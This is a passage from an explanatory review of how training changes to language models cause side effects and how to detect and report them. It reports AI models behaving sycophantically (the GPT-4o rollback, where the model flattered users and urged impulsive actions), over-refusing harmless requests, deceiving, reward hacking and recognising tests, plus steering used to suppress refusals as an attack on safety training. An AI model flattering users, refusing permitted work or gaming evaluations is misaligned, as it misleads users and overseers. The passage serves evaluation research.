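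The flexible parser ranks SimPO fourth at 7 billion parameters. That ranking may be wrong, because the flexible parser scores SimPO lower than the strict one does, which should rarely happen. The most likely reason is that SimPO's answers continue after the final number, as the layer-skipping model's did. Nobody can say which method was best without seeing the answers. Under both parsers, SimPO trails SFT by more than 12 points at 1.5 billion parameters but doesn't trail it at 7 billion, which is reason enough to test a method at the size its users will run.

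To measure side effects, Li averaged scores on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of six methods (these five and SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning) were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.47 apart on this average. The average hides no collapse here, because no method changed any of the three scores by more than 0.68 points. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task that the training targets. However, Li checked for side effects on only these three multiple-choice tests, and didn't test programming or instruction following. Meng and colleagues used the opposite setup, training for chat, and found the large losses in mathematics.

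### Repeating it at several training strengths

Preference methods have settings that control how far training moves the model, and a comparison usually tries one value of each. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three seven-billion-parameter models at 13 values of DPO's main setting, β, from 0.0005 to 0.1. The main finding was that ability doesn't rise or fall steadily with β. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure, but in the original derivation of DPO, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a larger value normally means a gentler change. The finding holds under either interpretation.

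Pollanen measured ability with 14 short probes, three of them on logic. Each score is the right answer's log-likelihood per token minus a wrong answer's, so a positive score counts as correct. Mistral-7B's average logic scores at seven neighbouring values were as follows.

| β | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic score | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

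It was negative at all six other values. Someone who tried only 0.008 would conclude that the model passes the logic probes, but with only 0.009 they would conclude that it fails.

Much of this pattern could be noise, because the sweep used only one seed. At β = 0.006, five seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as the highest score in the table, and Pollanen reports that the sign flips between seeds near the edges of the positive band. The average also hides failures on individual probes. At β = 0.010, the score of +0.04 combines −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the model fails two of the three. The results show convincingly that a single run at a single β is unreliable, but they are weak evidence for a special band of β values.

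Pollanen also tested whether a loss persists after β is lowered. Over five seeds, models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had a mean logic score of +0.29. Models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01 scored −0.12. Pollanen interprets this as a lasting effect of the higher value, but the second group also trained for twice as long, and the study did not include a group trained for all 400 steps at 0.01.

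In the SimPO experiments, halving the learning rate removed most of the drop in GSM8K score on Llama-3-Instruct, which is a stronger reason to vary the strength of training. A drop at one setting is evidence about that setting, and attributing the drop to the method requires seeing it across the range of settings people would reasonably use.

### Lost or only unexpressed

If a score recovers under a different prompt or parser, the model can evidently still do the task. A score that stays low may mean that the ability is gone or that nobody has found the right prompt, and researchers have several ways to tell which.

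One check is to see whether brief retraining brings the ability back. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The test was to retrain the model for one pass on half of the old task's data and then score it on the other half. The facts in one half can't be inferred from those in the other, so a high score on the second half would mean that the model had kept them. The model did score high, and the paper calls such cases spurious forgetting. The test is harder to interpret for a skill such as arithmetic, because practice on half the problems teaches a model to solve the rest. A researcher would have to show that the trained model relearns the skill faster than a model that never had it.

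Another test is to sample many answers to each question. If the model usually fails a question but gets it right at least once in 64 tries, it can still solve it. This test works only for open-ended questions, since 64 guesses among four options will almost always include the right one. The same measure can show a loss that ordinary scores miss. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly improved single-answer accuracy on a sample of the training problems, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 tries fell.

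Looking inside the model is a more direct approach. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on invented biographies and then on new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly returned although the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly eroded. The collapse came from a shift in the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the answers in the new data. The differences between the facts survived, and subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse. Smaller changes, specific to each fact, built up separately and caused the lasting loss. A low score during the collapse would have looked like permanent damage, because accuracy at one point in training doesn't show whether a fact is hidden or erased.

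A missing ability and one that the prompt fails to elicit may harm users equally, since a person who asks a question once, in ordinary words, gets a wrong answer in both cases. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that formatting differences as minor as bold type should count only in tests designed to measure formatting, such as IFEval. That is right when a person reads the answer. But if a program looks up the section name in a database, writing "1" for "Item 1" can break it, and Yuan's strict scorer would be more realistic. The most important prompt, parser and length limit for a decision are those the finished product will use.

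Anyone repairing a model needs to know whether a lower score reflects lost ability or answers in the wrong form. The Qwen model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained to reason in Greek scored 83.3% on mathematics, down from 92.9%. Among answers that included the final line the prompt asked for, it scored 95.8%, compared with 96.0% before. Questions that produce a complete answer may be easier than the rest, so this comparison may make the trained model look slightly better than it is. Still, most of the apparent loss in mathematics came from answers that lacked the final line. A later round of reinforcement learning cut the share of such answers across all the Greek tests from 24% to 2.5%.

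## Searching for side effects outside the test suite

Every check so far covers only tasks that someone has tested. If nobody tested an ability, no aggregation rule can reveal its loss, whether it uses the mean, the vote or the worst drop. Finding such losses takes more tests, and because nobody can test everything, it helps to know where damage tends to appear.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

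In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing in more detail.

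Most of the test results had looked good. OpenAI ran datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, then gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive results from users.

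Those results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user trial counted the same kind of ratings, so a model trained on that signal would probably do well in the trial.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company published no scores with this account, so outsiders can't verify it. If it is right, testing each change separately would have missed the problem, so tests should be run on the final model with all the changes combined.

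OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and treat behavioural problems, such as those with deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. The sycophancy tests guard against a failure the company now knows about, but taking testers' vague complaints seriously is more useful against the next one, because in this case people noticed something before it showed up in any metric.

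### Tasks close to the training target

Training often damages capabilities closely related to what it was meant to change. This is easy to study in machine unlearning because the target is specific. Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon, and leave the rest alone.

*FALCON* (2025) introduces an unlearning method and reports its effect on Yi-6B-Chat by MMLU subject. Accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 50.98% to 28.27%, as intended. The table gives some of the MMLU results, with unpaired standard errors.

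| Subject | Before | After | Change | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 61.86 | 60.30 | −1.56 | −2.8 |
| Virology | 46.99 | 31.33 | −15.66 | −3.0 |
| High school biology | 77.74 | 67.74 | −10.00 | −2.8 |
| Medical genetics | 74.00 | 69.00 | −5.00 | −0.8 |
| College biology | 65.97 | 62.50 | −3.47 | −0.6 |
| College medicine | 64.74 | 64.74 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| College mathematics | 31.00 | 36.00 | +5.00 | +0.7 |

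Virology fell ten times as far as the overall score and ended not much above the 25% expected from guessing. *FALCON* presents these results as evidence that the model keeps its general knowledge. Some of the virology questions may overlap with what the method was supposed to remove, but that is harder to argue for high school biology. With 57 subjects, a few large drops will occur by chance, but a sceptic would have named these two in advance. College medicine didn't change at all, so a subject's relation to the removed material is a reason to check it but doesn't reliably predict damage.

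Multiple-choice questions may also miss damage that shows up when the model has to write. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from the texts that a model was meant to forget and had a language model write harmless open-ended questions around them. They discarded any question that could be answered from those texts, which left 105 for one unlearning method and 161 for the other three. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and before unlearning none received a 1, which usually meant an incomplete or nonsensical answer.

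| Unlearning method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Neighbouring questions scoring 1 after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 | 57.4 | 45.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5 | 51.2 | 38.5% |
| GAKL | 53.5 | 51.6 | 75.2% |
| NPOGD | 53.5 | 53.6 | 31.7% |

RMU disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes the texts to be forgotten, and the other three methods train the model away from those texts. After NPOGD, the model's MMLU score rose very slightly, but nearly a third of its answers to the neighbouring questions got the lowest possible score. After RMU, the model couldn't give a coherent answer to a question about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

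TruthfulQA scores rose under LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, probably because all three methods used TruthfulQA as the data to preserve during training. Scores on a benchmark used this way don't measure whether the model kept knowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Tasks far from the target

*RippleBench* (2025) measures how far the damage from unlearning spreads beyond the biology part of WMDP. It starts with 584 topics from the test and extends outwards through 999 levels of distance, with more than 2,600 questions at each level and about 353,000 in total. After unlearning with ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became less related. Two other methods, TAR and GradDiff, caused steep drops at every distance. Testing only neighbouring topics would have found damage from all three methods, but would not have shown that the damage was local for ELM and general for the other two.

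Studies define distance differently. Ko and colleagues started from shared keywords, while *RippleBench* uses a separate text model to compare the meanings of topics. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that also take images, defines closeness by the model's own internal representations, so two questions that seem unrelated to a person can count as close.

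Ko and colleagues used an adaptive search to find failures that no topic list would suggest. They trained a second language model to write questions, rewarding it when the question was valid and the unlearned model answered badly, with a bonus for variety. They kept the questions that earned the top reward, removed invalid ones and near-duplicates, and also gave the rest to the original model. This left 75 questions for RMU. The original model averaged 7.7 out of 10 on these questions, while the unlearned model scored 1 on 98.7% of them.

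The search kept only questions that the unlearned model had answered terribly, so the 98.7% is not a failure rate. It shows that such questions exist and that the original model could answer them. The 45.7% for neighbouring questions is a better indication of how common failures are, because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers. The search would be fairer if it also looked for questions that the original model fails and the changed model answers well.

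Repairing the failures that one search finds doesn't stop another search from finding more. When Ko and colleagues retrained the LLMU model on the questions they had found, its average score on neighbouring questions recovered from 3.5 to more than 7. But harmful answers also returned, at a rate of 10% with one training objective and 90% with another, and a new search found new failures. They also repeated the unlearning with the discovered questions added to the data to preserve. After three rounds, 91.7% of the questions found by a fresh search still got the lowest score. Developers who train on the failures they find therefore need new questions to test whether the model has improved.

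### Social and moral behaviour

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher runs the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that don't, then subtracts the average internal activity on the second set from the average on the first. The result is a direction associated with the behaviour. Adding it while the model runs strengthens the behaviour, and removing it weakens the behaviour. Researchers have tested steering for an unusually wide range of side effects, so it is a good guide to what a narrow suite can miss.

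Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models with 18 datasets. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less (make fewer false or unsupported statements) or to show less bias, and then measured the behaviours they had not targeted. If those *n* datasets change by Δ₁ to Δₙ, their measure of side effects is the root mean square,

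√((Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) / *n*).

Squaring the score changes before averaging them prevents gains from cancelling losses, and it dilutes a single loss less than a plain mean does. If one of 16 scores falls by 40 points and the rest don't change, the mean falls by 2.5 points, but the root mean square change is 10. The root mean square doesn't distinguish gains from losses, so an improvement in moral judgement counts the same as an equal decline.

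Side effects on reasoning were below 2% in every case. Those on social behaviour and normative judgement were larger, exceeding 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and averaging about 5% on the other two models. Social behaviour covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations needlessly. Normative judgement covers common-sense morality and political views. A suite made up only of ability tests would have missed these larger side effects.

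Individual results were much larger than these averages. Some social behaviours got worse by up to 76%, and suppressing refusals worsened common-sense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right, so finding no side effects in one model is weak evidence that another will have none.

Many of these side effects came from suppressing refusals, which is a way of attacking a model's safety training, so they are less relevant to alignment. But a developer might well want to steer a model to stop contradicting the text in its prompt. Doing this to Llama-3.1-8B made it more biased, less moral and more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the steering was applied only to certain prompts.

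The good result on reasoning has limits too. It rests on two multiple-choice datasets, although a separate test with long documents also found little change. Siu and colleagues discarded any steering strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, so the 2% figure applies to fairly gentle steering. Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

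### Forecasting which behaviours will change

Testing every behaviour after every change takes a lot of work, so it would help to forecast which behaviours a change will affect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured the side effects themselves. They listed 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent, and found directions that reliably steered about 50 of them on each of three models. They applied each direction at five strengths to 96 prompts and had a judge model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

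Steering one behaviour had a significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of the more than 3,000 pairs of behaviours, after correction for false alarms. That is 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation. Steering a model to take more initiative, for example, also tends to make it explain more and write less concisely.

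A common shortcut is to compare steering directions, assuming that steering along one will affect behaviours whose directions are similar. Similarity predicted the effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of their variation. One reason is that two behaviours often affect each other differently, which a symmetric similarity measure can't capture. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs that affected each other significantly, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign like this. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict its effect on refusals, which undermines the popular use of that similarity as a safety check.

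Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only ordinary, unsteered text, and it has three parts:

- *v*ᵢ, the direction for behaviour *i* at the layer where steering would add it.
- *W*, a linear map that estimates how a change at that layer will look a few layers later.
- *r*ⱼ, a linear probe that reads behaviour *j* from the activity at the later layer.

The predicted effect of steering *i* on *j* is the inner product ⟨*Wv*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ⟩, which is positive if behaviour *j* should increase and negative if it should decrease. Fitting the map and the probes took between 1,288 and 2,039 answers per model.

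The method got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at ranking all the effects of a single steering direction, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 when the steered behaviour was new to it. Two halves of the measurements correlated at 0.83 to 0.91, so the method missed much of the predictable variation.

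The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was measured. Some behaviours shift easily whatever the steering is meant to change, and a list of them identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. A team that tests many methods on one model could build its own list from past measurements and check those behaviours first.

Forecasts of this accuracy can help to choose tests but can't replace them, because about a quarter of the predicted signs are wrong. The evaluation also left out about a third of the behaviours because the probes couldn't recognise them reliably. A more basic doubt is whether the judge model's scores are right. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but people who rated answers without knowing how they had been steered reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours.

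### When the side-effect score is itself an average

A wide search produces many numbers, which researchers are then tempted to average. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. It tracked eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. One baseline was plain prompting, in which another model writes a short instruction that goes before the user's request.

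Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. On the larger model, the method A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a side-effect score of 0.12.

To calculate that side-effect score, Yang and colleagues divided the deterioration on each of eleven measures by the measure's full range, then averaged the results with equal weight. A score of 0.12 means that the deteriorations, minus any improvements, add up to 1.32. That total could come from a loss of 12% of the range on every measure, or from the complete loss of one ability and 32% of another, with the other nine measures unchanged.

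Yang and colleagues tested whether the result depended on equal weights. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often some steering method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, prompting stayed unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When the draws favoured weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure dropped to 88.6% on the smaller model and 92.1% on the larger one. The conclusion is therefore more reliable for readers who care about all eleven effects than for those who care about only one or two.

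The methods' ranking also changed from one measure to another. The rankings agreed more on the larger model, but the ranking by false refusals (refusing harmless requests) correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A method that appears to do little harm to knowledge and fluency may still make the model refuse more harmless requests.

Even eleven measures do not cover every side effect. The mathematics test used only the easiest level of the MATH benchmark, so it could miss a loss on harder problems. Changing the language of the prompts exposed further damage. Compared with the unsteered model in the same language, 11 of 13 methods on the smaller model made answers stray further from the user's instruction in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English. Translating an existing test is a fairly easy way to widen the search.

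### Comparing outputs before and after

All the measurements above require someone to name a behaviour first, but an open-ended comparison does not. The researcher gives the starting model and the changed model the same varied prompts, collects several answers from each, and shows them in random order to readers who don't know which model wrote each one. The readers describe any differences they notice, and the researcher tests those differences on fresh prompts before treating them as real.

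The prompts should be varied enough to bring out different behaviours. Ong and colleagues used ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline harmful requests. A model that has started to flatter people may show no sign of it when fixing a function but show it clearly when replying to someone who is angry. It is worth saving the answers so that a judge can score them again later for behaviours nobody had thought of at the time.

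Tests that score single answers can miss problems that develop over a conversation. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, uses one model to hold conversations with the model under test. The auditor gets a description of a failure and invents situations that might bring it out. A judge then scores the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so a long polite exchange doesn't dilute one bad turn. Petri's scenarios are open-ended, but the auditor still looks for the failures described to it.

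### Held-out tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) combined several of these approaches in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept back another that the agents never saw or heard about.

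Each held-out benchmark had to test the same cause of failure with different material. The one for jailbreaks used a new family of attacks, and the one for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model processes) used a new setting in which the model had tools. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used these benchmarks to choose which leading methods to examine further, so they treated Petri, which they had not used for any choice, as the final test. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure.

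These are strong checks on whether an improvement is real, but they don't test for side effects. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same cause as the training, and each Petri audit tested for the failure the method was meant to fix. A method could pass both kinds of check for jailbreaks and still make the model more sycophantic.

The researchers addressed this in a later experiment, in which an agent wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Petri covered all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it recognise more often that it was being tested. This is closer to what a comparison of alignment methods needs, because it runs every method through the tests designed for the others.

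### What MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval can stand in for

In the ten main experiments, Chen and colleagues checked for loss of general ability with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. They rejected a method if its 95% interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. GSM8K scores fell by 10.0 points for the method against reward hacking. All of these methods still passed. Chen and colleagues explain that the rule catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so passing it rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss of ability.

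The rule also misses drops that an ordinary significance test would detect. With 200 questions and a starting score near 70%, two 95% intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points, whereas an unpaired test of the difference would detect a drop of about 9. All ten scores fell, which would happen about once in a thousand times if each score were independent and equally likely to rise or fall. The true odds are less extreme because the runs used the same questions and some shared a starting model, but the methods probably do reduce instruction-following ability somewhat.

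Larger samples would fix the leniency, but not the choice of tasks. Each of the three benchmarks can miss damage close to what it tests:

- Chen and colleagues scored MMLU by which of the four letters the model rated most likely, so the model didn't have to write an answer. Damage to its writing could go unnoticed, as it largely did when Ko and colleagues tested unlearned models.
- GSM8K should catch a model that has become incoherent, or one that can no longer calculate, but school problems are a poor guide to harder mathematics.
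- A model can pass all of IFEval's automatic checks and still misjudge what the user wanted.

None of them tests programming, long documents, tool use, other languages or how a model treats an upset user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure.

A benchmark can stand in for an untested ability only if the training tends to damage both together. Correlations across a leaderboard of unrelated models don't establish that. Testing a few of the methods on a much wider suite, including tasks near the training target and tests of social behaviour, would give more direct evidence. If a method damages abilities measured by the wider suite but scores on the three benchmarks hold steady, those benchmarks can't stand in for the damaged abilities, and the remaining methods need the wider tests as well.

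## Reporting the worst drop and choosing a method

Testing for more side effects adds columns to the table of changes used to choose a method. The choice is hardest for safety training, which can cause both large safety gains and large capability losses. Averaging the two into one index can rank a model first even if it has lost half its reasoning score.

### Safety and reasoning in one index

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. After that training, it gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful prompts, up from 16.7% for the chat model it was built from. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, using two datasets. Each DirectRefusal example has a harmful question, a short fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. The SafeChain examples have long reasoning before the answer.

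They measured reasoning on AIME 2024, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The last column below is an index added here for illustration. It is the average of the mean reasoning score and the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmless answer.

| Version | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Mean | Harmful answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% | 51.5 |
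| DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% | 65.8 |
| SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% | 62.8 |

The index ranks the DirectRefusal version first, although it scores lower on all three reasoning tests than the chat model did before any reasoning training. DirectRefusal beats SafeChain only if harmlessness has more than 44% of the weight. If all four tests count equally, SafeChain comes first with 59.5 and DirectRefusal last with 49.2. The harmonic mean of reasoning and harmlessness, which penalises a low score on either, also puts SafeChain first, with 62.1 against about 49 for each of the other two.

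An index always ranks some model first, whatever weights it uses. Suppose a team needs harmful answers below 10% and no reasoning loss above 10 points. None of the three models meets both requirements, so the team should train another one.

The safety gain may also be smaller than it looks. The DirectRefusal version probably benefited because its questions and the test prompts both come from the BeaverTails collection. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

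They repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, measuring reasoning with GPQA alone. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's score by only 1 point. It lowered the score of the other, LIMO, by 8 points without making it safer, as harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

### Reducing the safety tax

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Work from 2026 has reduced it considerably, though some of the reported averages still hide losses.

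Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite each safety example in its own words, and then trained it on the rewritten examples. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered its mean score on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5, while training on the rewritten data lowered it only to 48.7. Even with the rewritten data, its MATH500 score fell from 81.4 to 65.6. It also gave fewer safe answers on one jailbreak test, 91.2% instead of 98.8%.

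With another safety dataset, STAR-1, rewriting raised the mean from 40.7 to 44.1, but the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 11.0 to 7.6. The starting model had scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro. Its questions have up to ten options, so 7.6 is below what random guessing would score. The model was probably failing to finish its answers or to give them in a readable form, which is worth checking before attributing the low score to lost knowledge.

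Other methods change when or how the model thinks about safety. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 training examples to change the structure of the model's reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that safety got worse only when reasoning was switched on. Its method trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason, and the paper reports reasoning scores comparable to the original model's.

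A third approach changes the training steps. In their work on safety alignment as continual learning, Sun and colleagues estimate which weight changes would hurt performance on small samples of general data, and remove that part from each safety update. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and then DPO, this reduced the largest loss, on IFEval, from 24.0 points to 9.6. Their "Avg. Gain" column is a poor guide to such losses. A rival method, STAIR, is listed there at +11.89 even though it lowered a Qwen model's IFEval score from 64.33 to 26.99.

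Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a similar correction in reinforcement learning and describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated. For a seven-billion-parameter model, their index, the harmonic mean of average safety and average ability, rose from 52.66 to 76.33, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73. These scores are consistent with a test of 166 questions, on which the drop would be a net loss of 10 correct answers, or 1.1 standard errors. The drop could easily be chance, but a test this small can't show that the model kept its programming ability.

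### Measures of the largest losses

The worst drop is the simplest summary that gains on other tasks can't improve. Several other measures cover what it leaves out. Let *b*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ be the scores on task *i* before and after the method. Let Δᵢ be the change in score and *m*ᵢ the margin. The table applies each measure to the two safety-trained versions of s1.1-32B, with a margin of 5 points chosen only for illustration.

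| Measure | Calculation | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst drop | Lowest Δᵢ | −42.8 (MATH500) | −10.0 (AIME) |
| 95% interval for that task | Δᵢ ± 1.96 standard errors | −47.8 to −37.8 | −34 to +14 |
| Lowest share retained | Lowest *a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ | 33% (AIME) | 75% (AIME) |
| Mean of the worst two | Average of the two lowest Δᵢ, counting gains as zero | −34.7 | −8.5 |
| Tasks beyond their margin | Number with Δᵢ below −*m*ᵢ | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

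The worst drop needs its interval. SafeChain's 10-point fall is three AIME problems out of 30, and the interval includes both a severe loss and a healthy gain. (These intervals are unpaired and not widened for picking the worst task.)

The share retained is useful when starting scores differ a lot, because losing 10 points from 20 is worse than losing 10 from 90. But like any ratio, it depends on where zero is set. DirectRefusal kept 60% of its GPQA score, but only 31% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both the before and after scores. Which of the three tests has the worst drop is different for each measure: points, raw share and corrected share. A report should identify the measure used, and the full list of changes lets readers apply another.

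Averaging the worst few changes picks up damage spread over several tasks, which the worst drop alone would miss. Counting gains as zero keeps them from cancelling out drops. For example, SLiC-HF's two lowest changes on Llama-3-Base are −0.52 and +0.51, and their plain average would be almost zero.

A Pareto comparison drops a method if another method is at least as good on every reported measure and better on at least one. This comparison doesn't use weights. It often leaves several methods, and choosing among them requires another rule, such as a gate.

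### A 2-point gate on the SimPO scores

A gate rejects a method if its score on any protected task falls by more than that task's margin, regardless of its average. The table below applies a 2-point gate to all six abilities in the Llama-3-Base scores from Meng and colleagues. The chat column shows the length-corrected win rate on their 805-question test, where the starting model scored 6.2%.

| Method | Chat win rate | Worst change | Lowest share retained | 2-point gate | Worse on chat and worst change than |
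|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 22.0% | −14.78 | 68% | Fails | |
| DPO | 18.2% | −7.65 | 83% | Fails | |
| R-DPO | 17.6% | −7.05 | 85% | Fails | |
| IPO | 14.4% | −23.65 | 49% | Fails | SimPO, DPO, R-DPO |
| KTO | 14.2% | −7.35 | 84% | Fails | R-DPO |
| SLiC-HF | 12.3% | −0.52 | 99% | Passes | |
| ORPO | 12.2% | −0.44 | 99% | Passes | |
| RRHF | 12.1% | −2.04 | 96% | Fails | SLiC-HF, ORPO |
| CPO | 10.8% | +0.10 | 100% | Passes | |

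The Pareto comparison eliminates IPO, KTO and RRHF, and the gate leaves CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF has the best chat score of these three, but it gains only 6.1 points over the starting model, less than 40% of the 15.8 points gained by SimPO, which the gate excludes.

Changing the margin often doesn't change which method is chosen. SLiC-HF has the best chat score among the passing methods at any margin from 0.52 points to just under 7.05, so margins of 2 and 5 points lead to the same choice. The choice changes to R-DPO at 7.05, DPO at 7.65 and SimPO at 14.78.

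RRHF fails by 0.04 points. It answered 27 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly than the starting model did, and it would have passed with 26 fewer. The unpaired 90% interval for the change in score runs from −5.2 to +1.2 points, so the scores don't establish whether the true drop exceeds the margin.

The passing results are also less certain than they look. Suppose the gate requires the lower end of each 90% interval to stay above −2, as in a non-inferiority test. With unpaired standard errors, only ORPO passes on all six tasks. CPO fails on GSM8K, where it gained 0.61 points but has a lower limit of −2.6, and SLiC-HF fails on ARC with a lower limit of −2.04. Both might pass with paired intervals.

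Errors in the measurements can also make a gate reject or accept the wrong method. In Qu and colleagues' retrained set, ORPO lost points in mathematics, so the same gate would reject it.

### Testing for safety instead of failing to find harm

Gates can differ greatly in strictness even when their margins are the same. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three ways to decide whether to release a changed model. If *D* is the observed change, σ its standard error, *m* the margin and *z* the number of standard errors required, the rules are:

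- Point estimate: release if *D* ≥ −*m*.
- No detected harm: release if *D* + *z*σ ≥ −*m*.
- Non-inferiority: release if *D* − *z*σ ≥ −*m*.

The no-detected-harm rule gets easier to pass as the test gets noisier. In their example, the model's true score falls by 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The model is released 56% of the time under the no-detected-harm rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the non-inferiority rule.

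They also simulated 32 tasks with 512 questions each, where one task's score had fallen by more than the allowed margin. The no-detected-harm rule released the model in 99.7% of trials, the point estimate in 41% and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The 99.7% figure is less serious than it sounds, because the fall exceeded the margin by only a tenth. But correcting for many tasks made the no-detected-harm rule more lenient, although such corrections usually make a test more cautious. With a single task, the rule released the harmful model in 92.7% of trials.

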